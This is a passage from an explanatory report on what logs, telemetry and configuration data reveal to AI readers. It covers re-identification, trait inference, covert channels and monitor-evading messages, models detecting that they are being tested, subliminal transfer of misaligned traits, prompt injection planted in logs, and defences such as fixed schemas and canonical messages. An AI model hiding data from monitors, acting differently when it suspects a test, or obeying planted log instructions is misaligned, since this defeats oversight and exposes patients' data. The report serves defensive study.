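Claude 4.5 identified the person in most of the ordinary analyses without being asked. GPT-5 rarely did this unless asked, so the difference came from how the models approached the task and not only from their ability to match records. Instructing the models not to link people reduced the rate in ordinary analyses to 7% or less for all three, but they also completed the original task slightly less often.

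The test made linking unusually easy. Its business questions required the model to combine the two tables, and real tables may have millions of rows and many people with similar records. Linking could still happen at the clinic if an engineer asks an agent why some bookings failed and gives it both the request log and the appointment list. The agent may match them by time and department, and report that user 48213 is a particular patient. Each file had its own access rules, but neither set covered reading the two files together.

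### Inferring age, gender and country

A reader can also infer personal traits without finding a name. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers excluded messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender or religion. Llama 3.3, an openly available model that is now two years old, then inferred each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. The researchers compared its F1 scores with those of two baselines: always guessing the most common answer, and XGBoost, a conventional classifier made of decision trees.

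| Trait | Most common answer | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The language model was much better at inferring country, somewhat better at gender and hardly better at age. Country was probably the easiest to infer because language is a clue. Brazilians, for example, often write in Portuguese. The filter targeted descriptions of the user, so it may also have left in messages that mentioned a local city or currency.

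The errors followed a pattern. The model mistook 165 of the 360 women for men and placed about half of the Pakistanis in another country, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In its explanations, it treated technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American and an interest in current technology as a sign of youth. More data will not necessarily correct such errors, because if the model treats every technical question from a female engineer as evidence that she is a man, a longer history will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

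Search and viewing histories are closer to telemetry than conversations are, and 212 of the Indian participants donated theirs as well. Llama 3.3 inferred religion better from YouTube searches (a score of 0.83) than from ChatGPT conversations (0.71). Google searches gave the best score for income (0.62), and conversations gave the best score for age (0.54). For gender, even the list of watched videos gave a score of 0.86, though always answering "male" would have scored 0.74 because 174 of the 212 participants were men. These histories also contain search terms and video titles, which reveal more than the numbered paths in the clinic's log.

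### What a phone reveals to an app

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes *Priva-See*, an experiment with 465 American phone users. An app built for the study collected their contacts, calendar entries, current location, ten photos and, on iPhones, reminders. Llama models used this data to make five inferences about each person. The participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate.

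Some of the accurate inferences were highly sensitive. A calendar entry for an ultrasound suggested a pregnancy, and one participant's data revealed an ADHD diagnosis and the medicine for it. About 8.5% of all inferences concerned medical conditions. Participants rated 62.3% of inferences accurate when the model's explanation mentioned telephone area codes, compared with 52.9% when it mentioned screenshots.

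The overall accuracy is hard to interpret because the models chose what to infer. Saying that someone owns a suburban home and has a moderate to high income is a safe guess about many Americans. Nearly a quarter of the inferences referred to "you or someone close to you", which makes them harder to get wrong. Other inferences just repeated what was in the data, such as an insurance policy number. Radway and colleagues mention that data brokers were right 24.4% of the time in an earlier study, but this does not show that the language models were twice as accurate, because the brokers had to get specific age and gender categories right.

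Many of the errors came from applying a true fact too broadly or to the wrong person. The models assumed that people in wealthy neighbourhoods were wealthy themselves, and misjudging income was the most common error. They also took a photo of a participant's daughter beside a horse as evidence that the participant owned or rode it.

Participants felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. A few were pleased to appear richer or more successful than they were. Others worried about who might believe the wrong inferences. One participant with little money feared that the tax authorities or a burglar might also think they were richer than they were.

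## What do configuration data and identifiers reveal about the system they come from?

The clinic's configuration file gives the address of its records database and shows that a fertility intake form exists but is turned off. An outsider could learn from these two lines how the clinic has arranged its computers and what it may offer next, even though neither line mentions a patient. This takes less skill than interpreting packet sizes or power curves, because engineers choose most names and settings so that other engineers will understand them.

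### Names, paths, versions and switches

The hostname `records-db-02.north.clinic.example` belongs to a database server that holds records. The 02 suggests there is also an 01, and `north` is probably a site or a region. An intruder looking for medical notes would know which machine to try first.

Some programs record the path of the folder where a developer built them, and these paths often contain the names of employees and projects. A file in Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, contained the folder name `myrtus`. Some analysts connected this with the myrtle plant and, through the Book of Esther, with Israel. Others read it as "my RTUs", since remote terminal units are devices that control industrial equipment. Nobody could tell from the path alone which reading was right.

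Version numbers can reveal weaknesses because public databases list known flaws by version. Version 2.4.49 of Apache, a popular web server, had a flaw that let attackers read files outside the website's folder. An attacker who sees that version in a log knows what to try, though the attack also depends on another setting. Some suppliers fix old versions without changing the number, so a reader may infer a flaw that no longer exists.

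The clinic's feature switch is good evidence that someone has worked on a fertility service, but weaker evidence that the clinic will launch one, since companies abandon many features before release.

Configuration files also contain the names of suppliers, which Canale and Soulis's detector uses to find unauthorised AI agents. It reads the settings in each user's profile that connect agents to outside tools, and the variables that hold the address of an AI service, then compares them with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 service entries. These settings remain on the computer when the agent is not running, but network evidence disappears much faster. If a provider shares its delivery network with other companies, the detector can identify a connection only during the one to five minutes that Windows stores the provider's name. The detector caught an intermittently active agent in about one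 scan in three.

### Certificate logs

Some configuration data is public by design. A certificate links a domain name to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can check that it has reached the right website. A system called Certificate Transparency publishes new certificates in public, searchable logs that nobody can edit, so that fraudulent ones can be found. Major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging.

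The logs also contain the names of machines that an organisation never meant to advertise. If the clinic obtained a certificate for `fertility-intake.clinic.example` to test its new form, anyone could find the name while the form was still switched off. At least one company has had product information appear in the logs before it announced the product. A software supplier that gives each customer a separate web address may reveal its customer list in the same way, and certificate dates can show how fast a service is growing.

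Some readers search the logs continuously. APNIC's *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023) compared machines named in the logs with a control group that was not. Over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, the named machines received more than 2,700 packets and the control group received none. IPv6 has too many addresses for anyone to try them all, so the senders almost certainly found the machines through the logs. Traffic to the domain name servers also surged at each certificate renewal. APNIC adds that the renewal cycle could reveal how an organisation develops its software, which would help an attacker choose a target.

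A reader can also use the names in the logs to guess names that are missing from them. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) describes a mass leakage of full domain names and, without a language model, uses parts of them to construct and look up new ones. A capable model might make better guesses by recognising a particular company's naming scheme, but the experiments with certificate logs did not test this. The clinic could keep individual names out of the logs by using a wildcard certificate, which covers everything directly under `clinic.example`, but any names already logged would remain there.

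### What serial numbers reveal

Identifiers with no meaning of their own can still reveal how much activity a system handles if it assigns them in order. Suppose an outsider orders from an online shop on the 1st of the month and receives order number 48,210, then orders again on the 30th and receives 61,410. The shop took about 13,200 orders in between, or about 455 a day. Multiplying the number of orders by a typical order value gives a rough estimate of sales.

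The calculation assumes that a single counter numbers all orders in steps of one. If abandoned orders also use up numbers, the true figure is lower. If the shop has a separate counter for each country, 13,200 covers only one country's orders.

A reader who sees only a random handful of numbers can still estimate the total. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured tanks. For August 1942, their method gave 327 tanks, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550. German records later showed 342. The standard formula for this problem is

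N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

where N is the estimated total, k is how many different numbers the reader has seen and m is the highest of them. Below m there are m − k unseen numbers, which form k gaps with an average length of m/k − 1. The formula assumes that the gap above m is about as long as the average gap below it, and adds that length to m.

Suppose a support ticket from the clinic contains five user numbers, the highest of which is 48213. The estimated number of accounts is 48,213 × 1.2 − 1, or about 57,900. If the clinic has 50,000 accounts, the estimate is 16% too high, which is a normal error for five user numbers. With twenty user numbers, the typical error would be about 5%.

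The formula requires that the numbers start at 1, have no gaps and are all equally likely to appear in the sample. The clinic's log probably doesn't meet the last condition. If new patients book more often than old ones, high numbers will appear too often and the estimate will tend to be too high. The estimate also includes closed accounts, because the formula estimates how many numbers the clinic has issued rather than how many patients it has now. None of this requires AI, although a model might be quicker to notice which columns in an unfamiliar log are counters.

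### Why incident telemetry exposes the defenders

The same log becomes much more sensitive during a break-in. An attacker's later steps usually depend on the earlier ones having worked, so the order of events shows which defences failed. Suppose the clinic's log contains three failed attempts to gain administrator rights, then a fourth attempt by a different method, then a command that only an administrator can run. The fourth method evidently worked. If the security software raised no alert at that time, a reader also knows it missed the attack. Anyone with a copy of the log could use the same method until the clinic blocks it.

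*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2026) cites the sensitivity of kernel telemetry as a reason not to send it to an outside AI provider. These records from the kernel, the core of an operating system, include the full text of every command, and therefore sometimes passwords. During an incident, they also show which machines the attacker controls and which methods of gaining higher privileges worked. The paper notes that researchers once found an AI provider's database of chat histories and secret access keys open to the public.

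They therefore tested whether models running on the defender's own machines could interpret the records. The models had to identify the technique used in each of 347 scripted attacks on Linux, choosing from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The best local model had the right technique among its first five guesses 67% of the time, and a leading cloud model did 24 to 28 percentage points better. A defender who keeps the records in-house therefore gets considerably less accurate results, while an outsider who obtains a copy can use whichever model interprets them best.

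Lupinacci and colleagues also found that the models gave nearly twice as many correct answers from a compact graph of the attacker's activity as from a full graph of the same session, so the models could use more of the information when they had less to read. The researchers gave them only data from the period of an attack, so the results do not establish that the models could find an attack in months of ordinary logs. The researchers also did not ask the models which defences had failed.

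Before capable models, a log could contain evidence of an attack for months without anyone understanding it. When the SolarWinds espionage campaign was disclosed in December 2020, the attackers had been inside victims' networks for about 14 months, and the victims' logs already contained suspicious network requests, program launches and login tokens. According to Lupinacci and colleagues, matching the campaign to more than 70 techniques required a manual comparison of reports from three security companies.

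### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

The most striking case of a model working out where configuration data came from concerns a few numbers that had been public since 2000. Computers use elliptic-curve cryptography to check digital signatures on websites, software and payments. That year NIST, the US standards agency, published five curves of the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that nearly all values of b should be secure, but that someone could in principle choose one that secretly weakens the encryption. To make this harder, the designers derived b from a 160-bit number called a seed by means of a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result.

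Someone could still have tried many seeds and kept one that produced a weak curve. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which gave no explanation for them. It was reasonable to suspect the NSA because it had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

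Human searchers relied on a reported recollection by Jerry Solinas, who had generated the seeds at the NSA. He was said to remember hashing a sentence like "Jerry deserves a raise", but not its exact wording. In 2023, after Solinas had died, Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* invited password crackers to find the sentences and warned that details of the story could be wrong.

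*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's model Claude without mentioning the sentence theory. The model solved it in less than half an hour. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used an ordinary random number generator from a 1990s programming library, and wrote a scanner to look for traces of one.

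The clue was in the seeds of a second, less popular family of NIST curves, called binary curves. Each seed consists of five 32-bit words. In four of the five binary-curve seeds, every word begins with a 0. A random seed has this pattern with a probability of 1/2⁵, or 1/32. NIST had published ten seeds across both families, and the probability that at least four of ten random seeds would have it is

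Σ C(10,i) × (1/32)^i × (31/32)^(10−i), for i from 4 to 10, = 1/5,810

This matches the figure that Owen quotes from Anthropic. It is not proof, because anyone who checks thousands of patterns will find some coincidences this rare. But the pattern fitted a generator called `lrand48`, which keeps a hidden 48-bit number, its state, and outputs only the top 31 bits, so the first bit is always 0 when the output is written as a 32-bit word.

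The generator calculates each state from the previous one:

next state = (a × state + c) mod 2⁴⁸

The constants a and c are public, and because a is odd, the calculation can also be run backwards. Once Claude had recovered a state from a seed, it could step back to the beginning of the run, where the last 16 bits of the state are fixed and the other 32 hold the starting number the program supplied. Recovering a state was harder for the five main curves because the program had kept only one byte from each output. Claude recovered those states with LLL, a standard algorithm for such problems.

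The starting numbers were clock times, in seconds since the beginning of 1970. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the number was 871,696,354, or 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program then drew 20 bytes at a time and tested whether each batch gave a suitable curve. The 1,842nd batch became the published seed. The same method explained the other four main curves and five more from an earlier standard, with starting times between May 1997 and April 1998.

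*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes an independent check made immediately afterwards. Valsorda wrote a separate program that generates the seeds from the recovered times, and awarded the bounty. There are about 2³⁹ ways to pick a second within two years and one of the first 7,026 batches, the highest number needed for any of the ten seeds. The chance that any of these combinations would reproduce a given 160-bit seed by accident is about 1 in 2¹²¹.

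The discovery also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Two cryptographers had described a way to hide a weakness that required 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30 bits, even if it could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable batches. Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, cautions that this does not prove mathematically that nobody looked for a hidden property.

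Several details remain unexplained. Valsorda's program found 11 other batches that would have given suitable curves, including the 876th in the P-256 run. Nobody knows why the NSA's program skipped them, though a bug is possible. The method has not explained the seed of one binary curve, B-163, or the base points of four of the main curves, which are the fixed points from which users calculate their public keys. The times recovered from the other binary-curve seeds fall in February 1984, but doubling them gives 17 April 1998. Anthropic suggests that the program may have halved the clock reading.

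### How far does the seed case apply to ordinary configuration data?

Neither the seeds nor the generator changed between 2000 and 2026. Anyone could read the seeds, but experts had assumed that only a lost sentence could explain their origin. A value that people judge meaningless can therefore turn out to be informative later, even if it has not changed. The answer was also more specific than most people would expect from random-looking digits, since it included the programming library and the second the program started.

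The case is weaker evidence that models can do what people cannot. The human searchers were looking for a sentence that never existed, and Claude did not start by assuming there was one. A specialist who suspected an old random number generator could have used the same long-established mathematics. Cook describes the work as largely brute force, with some cleverness in choosing what to try. Like SCAgent's search for leaks on the iPhone, the case suggests that models are useful for finding hypotheses. But it is a single success that the model's maker chose to announce, and nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many similar puzzles the model failed to solve.

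Most configuration data would be harder to explain with such certainty. The NSA's program used a weak generator, and a secure one would have left no usable pattern. The seeds also allowed an exact test, because a correct theory had to reproduce all 160 bits. A reader who guesses that `north` is a hospital site, or that the fertility form will launch in the spring, has no such test. These guesses may often be right, but the reader cannot tell which from the file alone.

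### What a model can infer about its own situation

An AI agent working inside a system also sees the system's names, paths and dates, and can use them to infer things about its own task, such as whether the work is real or a test. An agent repairing the clinic's booking site might notice that the hostnames end in `.example`, a suffix reserved for documentation, that every file dates from the same minute, or that a folder is named after a known benchmark.

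*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, based on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. The models saw whole transcripts, so these scores do not show how much paths, dates or names contributed.

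Models also mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did so in about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated safety tests. That figure counts only suspicions the model expressed, so it is not comparable with the AUC. More capable models have since replaced both of these models and may have higher rates.

An AUC of 0.83 leaves a lot of uncertainty when tests are rare. If the scores follow the normal distributions assumed earlier, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real tasks would catch about 53% of tests. If 1% of all tasks were tests, only about 5% of flagged tasks would be tests.

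## Can logs carry hidden messages?

In the cases so far, readers extracted information that nobody had deliberately put into the data. A program can also hide information there on purpose. For example, a dishonest programmer could encode a message in the clinic's log by altering the delays. Engineers studied such messages decades before AI could read a log. AI models add to the problem because they now write logs as well as read them, and may act on what they read.

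### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs a program owned by someone else on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from opening any other files, but it may still pass the data to that owner. Such a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a miscalculation would at least leave the customer with a wrong result as evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing these leaks the confinement problem.

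The problem is hard because a running program has many effects that other people can observe. The program's owner must get a copy of the bill, for example, so the program could encode data in the amount. It could also vary its load on the machine, which changes how fast other programs run. Lampson noted that any effect, however small, is enough, because suitable coding can get a message through the noise. Total isolation would prevent this, but Lampson considered it impractical, since the program could not even call the operating system.

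In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls being disturbed by such a channel as a newcomer. Millen had just proved mathematically that the core of a secure operating system obeyed its access rules. The system's designer then explained that a program with access to secrets could still signal to a less privileged one by using up the disk quota. Free disk space can therefore carry a deliberate message as well as leak information by accident, as it did on the iPhone.

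Engineers distinguish two kinds of covert channel. In a storage channel, the sender changes something the receiver can look up, such as free disk space. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver measures it. The clinic's log could serve as either, because a program can influence both what a line contains and when it appears.

Logs also suit hidden messages better than most shared resources. Millen mentions that the receiver normally has to run at the same time as the sender, but a log preserves times and delays, so an accomplice can read them weeks later. Reading the log arouses no suspicion either, because many people at the clinic and its vendor are allowed to do it.

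### How much could a log carry?

A defender rarely knows how a sender would hide a message, but can estimate the most that a field could carry. If the sender can choose freely among k equally likely values, the limit is

capacity per line = log₂(k) bits

If whoever writes a log can freely choose between two values for a field, that field can carry one bit per line, so a 256-bit encryption key takes 256 lines. With 16 values to choose from, the field carries four bits per line and the key takes 64 lines. If several fields can be chosen independently, their bits add up.

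In the estimate log₂(k), k should count only the values the sender can choose. A request number may have billions of possible values, but it can't carry a hidden message if a trusted program assigns the numbers in order. A sender who wants to avoid attention must also choose common values more often than rare ones, which lowers the capacity. A defender can therefore use log₂(k) as a cautious, high estimate without guessing the sender's method.

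Noise lowers the capacity too. If random disturbances flip each bit with probability p, information theory gives

capacity per line = 1 + p log₂(p) + (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits

With 40% of the bits flipped, each line carries 0.029 bits, so sending the key takes at least 8,800 lines. Noise blocks the message completely only at p = 0.5, when the received bits are independent of those sent.

A busy system can produce that many lines in less than a second. Aghili and colleagues cite large systems that write at least 33,000 lines a second. A single dishonest program would control only a fraction of these, but if it controlled 1% of the lines and hid one bit in each, it could still send over 300 bits per second.

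### Why a low rate does not protect a short secret

In 1985, the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classifies a channel's rate as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. A rate below one bit per second is acceptable in most settings, but systems should be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. Slow channels are tolerated because closing them can make a system slower for its legitimate users.

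The time a message takes at these rates depends on its length:

| Secret | 100 bits per second | 1 bit per second | 1 bit in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit user number (27 bits) | 0.3 seconds | 27 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
| Encryption key (256 bits) | 2.6 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Scanned document (1 megabyte) | 22 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |

The thresholds give some protection to large files but almost none to a key. Millen raised this objection in the 1990s, asking how long a 512-bit key would stay secret if it leaked at one bit per second. It would be fully exposed in less than nine minutes. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* therefore separates systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes from those that fail only if information escapes at a high, continuous rate. It challenges the traditional use of channel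 capacity as the measure of danger.

For a short secret, the defender has to limit the total amount that can leak while the secret matters. If the clinic keeps a 256-bit key for a year, leaking one bit every 34 hours is enough to reveal all of it. Replacing the key more often helps, because bits leaked from the old key become useless. But the clinic can't replace a medical fact, such as whether a patient is pregnant, which takes only one bit to leak.

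Sending such a message is difficult in practice. Millen points out that an attacker has to plant a program that can find the sensitive data, encode it and send it over a long period without triggering an alarm. According to Millen, when people at a workshop wondered whether anyone had tried this, the security expert Bob Morris answered only "Yes". An AI agent could make some of these steps easier, since companies often give agents access to sensitive data and let them write messages as part of their work.

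### How number sequences can pass on a model's traits

Information can also pass between AI models without anyone deliberately sending it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They studied distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs.

In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They collected 30,000 answers and discarded any that were not plain number lists. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The experiment gave similar results with nine other animals and trees. Numbers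 from a model that had not been given a favourite animal had no comparable effect, so the change did not come from training on numbers in general.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student in this way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes the model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They had this model generate number lists and removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions, including calls for crime and violence, almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of two well-behaved teachers.

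The effect depends on training. Putting the owl teacher's numbers in the model's prompt, instead of training the model on them, did not shift its preferences towards owls. An AI agent that only reads a log is therefore unlikely to pick up traits this way.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that subliminal learning can arise in any neural network when teacher and student start with identical weights. The simplest case illustrates why. Suppose the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

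student's change = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The scalar product of the two changes indicates whether they point in similar directions:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The product can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever data it trains on. Except in rare cases where the product is exactly zero, imitating the teacher's number lists also moves the student a little towards the teacher's preference for owls. The argument requires the same J for both models, so it does not apply to models with different starting weights. It also covers only one small step, so it does not establish how strong the effect will be after long training.

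### Does the student need the same base model?

Most experiments are consistent with this explanation. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model.

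However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between models that did not share a base. They used small open models whose starting weights and training data are known, and measured how much more likely the student became to name the teacher's animal. The table shows their results for the Pythia family:

| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
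|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. To find out which property of the numbers carried the preference, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Shuffling the data would preserve these frequencies, so it would not reliably remove a trait.

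Traits more complex than a favourite animal can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, a student trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of its games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. But the chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which an ordinary log does not contain. The letter-counting result is more relevant to logs because that student needed only the teacher's text.

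### Training models on logs

None of these studies used logs as training data, but a company might train a model on its logs to diagnose faults. The risk depends largely on who or what wrote the logs. A conventional web server writes the clinic's request log, so a model trained on it has no teacher model whose traits it could acquire. But if an AI agent chooses settings or writes status messages, those lines are a model's output, like the number lists.

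A model trained on such lines could acquire the agent's faults, especially if both came from the same base model. This could easily happen at a company that uses one supplier's model for everything. Removing suspicious lines would not be enough, because the number lists in the experiments had already passed a strict filter. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where models and data come from. For logs, this would mean recording which model wrote each line and not training other models with the same base on that line. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest that this would greatly weaken the effect but might not eliminate it.

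### Instructions planted in logs

A hidden message can also be meant for the AI that reads the log. A language model receives its task and its data as one stream of text, so it may mistake a sentence in the data for an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

*LogJack* (2026) explains that error messages often repeat the input that caused them, so any user who can trigger an error may be able to plant a sentence in a log without breaking into anything. *LogJack* is a set of 42 test cases for AI agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Ten are harmless controls, and the others contain planted instructions, six of which try to make the agent run an attacker's code. An agent that obeyed would act with its own permissions, which may be much wider than those of the person who planted the text.

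Taking away an agent's tools makes such attacks less harmful but does not prevent them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an AI analyst that can only label events, summarise incidents and recommend responses. An attacker still benefits if the analyst labels a break-in as harmless or leaves it out of the summary, because staff may respond too late. The clinic's policy does not cover this danger, because it rates the log only by what readers could learn from it, not by who can write to it.

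One defence is to separate data from instructions, so that the model reads little or no text from outsiders. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a tool that gives a language model only sample lines from a log and has it write a program to search the whole log. A planted sentence outside the sample cannot influence how the model writes the program. Sieve also instructs the model to treat the sample lines as examples of the log's format, not as commands. This instruction is weaker protection because it relies on the model to follow one piece of text and ignore another.

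When part of a log is untrusted, the paper suggests removing suspicious text before the log goes to the model, having a person review the program, or generating several programs and comparing their results. It also recommends giving the search results the same classification as the log. At the clinic, however, the log and the search results would both still be classified "low".

### Fixed schemas, batches and padding

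A log gives stronger protection if it has a fixed schema, which lists the fields a line may contain and the values each may take, with no room for sentences. If the clinic's server recorded error number 14 instead of the text that caused the error, an outsider could not plant an instruction there. A program that hides messages in the log could also fit less into each line. A line with one of twelve departments and one of eight error numbers has 96 possible values, so it can carry at most 6.6 bits.

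A canonical form allows only one way of writing each value, so differences in spelling, spacing or order cannot carry a message. A trusted program has to convert the values to this form, because a dishonest sender could skip the step. Lampson proposed a similar principle called masking, in which the customer determines everything that the untrusted program puts into a channel. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from a published price list, and the program could only accept or refuse the job.

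Neither measure hides the size or timing of a message. As with encrypted traffic, padding messages to a uniform length hides their size. Batching hides their timing by collecting messages and releasing them on a fixed schedule. This is better than adding random delays, which only reduce the capacity of a timing channel, because a fixed schedule makes the release times independent of what the sender does (Metere, 2026, *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*).

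Batching protects a log only if the collector also changes the times recorded in each line. If the clinic sends its log to the vendor once an hour but leaves every timestamp and delay exact, an accomplice can still read them. Rounding each delay to the nearest 50 milliseconds would destroy a message hidden in single milliseconds. The programmer could switch to longer delays, but staff would be more likely to notice those. Rounding can also make faults harder to find, because engineers often need exact times to trace them.

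Metere, who works for a security company, combines such measures with a limit on how many suspicious bits an agent may send to each destination. The program holds back or cancels further suspicious messages once the agent reaches the limit. Metere tested it against fifteen known methods of hiding data and reports that almost nothing got through, but an attacker could invent another method. Metere acknowledges that the agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message at all.

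Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose building these controls into the operating system. Agents could not open network connections themselves. A gateway would check every field against a schema, pad messages and control when they are sent. As a design proposal, the paper gives no evidence of how much information would still escape or how much the agents would slow down.

Some covert channels will remain in any useful system. The 1993 guide to them in *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government security manuals, therefore covers auditing channels as well as eliminating them and limiting how fast they can carry data. Auditing can alert the clinic that someone is using a channel, but by then a short secret may already have leaked.

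### An experiment with canonical messages

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a strict format can work without disrupting a task. The paper found that an AI agent could pass on private information in ordinary-looking messages that most monitors failed to flag, and then tested whether a canonical form could prevent this.

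In the experiment, a small language model read invented reports of computer faults and wrote a message about each one. A fixed program read the fault's type and severity from the message and either chose one of 16 routes for handling the fault or rejected the message. Each report also contained a private yes-or-no fact unrelated to the route. Pandey and colleagues added a trusted converter that replaced every message with one of 17 standard ones, one for each route and one for rejection. The fixed program made the same decision with and without the converter in all 57,344 comparisons.

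With 17 possible values, a message can carry at most log₂(17), or 4.1 bits. The limit on the private fact is much lower. When the route is correct, the standard message depends only on the fault and cannot reveal anything else about the report. Only wrongly routed messages can do that. If ε is the share of messages with a wrong route, and the private fact is equally likely to be true or false for every route, then

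information about the private fact ≤ 2ε bits per message

The limit is the mutual information between the fact and the standard message, for someone who already knows the correct route. The model chose the wrong route for 115 of 8,192 messages, or 1.4%, so the limit was 0.028 bits. It applies to any method of hiding the fact, even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. A sender could exceed it only by making more routing errors, which the operators could count.

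Even so, small leaks can add up. For private information longer than one bit, the corresponding limit in this experiment was 0.163 bits per message. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 1,570 messages, which a busy agent might send in a day. The limit also doesn't cover information carried by message timing, which the converter did not control.

The experiment used one artificial task and one small model. The mathematical limit applies more widely, but only where the receiver can work from a short list of standard messages. Many of the clinic's log fields, such as department and error type, could meet that condition. But an engineer investigating an unfamiliar fault may need the original error text, because nobody could have listed that fault beforehand.

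## How far can telemetry be made safe to share, and at what cost?

The clinic sends its monitoring vendor a full copy of the request log. It could remove the user numbers or send only hourly totals, but an engineer looking for a fault may need the same details that identify a patient.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves | What engineers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the user number | The link between a patient's visits | The page, time and size of each visit | The means to follow a fault that affects one patient |
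| Replacing it with a code | The number itself | The patient's whole history under a new label | Little, if the code stays the same |
| Coarsening times and values | Fine detail | Patterns over hours and days | The exact order of events |
| Sampling less often | Fast rhythms and most single events | Slow or repeated patterns | Rare faults |
| Aggregating before collection | Individual lines | Facts about groups | The means to look up a request |
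| Adding noise | Certainty about any one record | Averages over many records | Accurate figures for small groups |
| Analysing locally | The outside company's copy | Everything, for anyone with access inside | The strongest hosted models |

### Replacing, coarsening and sampling

A code protects an identifier only if nobody can recalculate it. If the clinic ran its user numbers through a public hash function, a reader could hash every number from 1 to 100,000 in a moment and find the one that produces the code in the log. A keyed hash prevents this because the reader would also need a secret key. Aghili and colleagues describe a tool that protects IP addresses this way.

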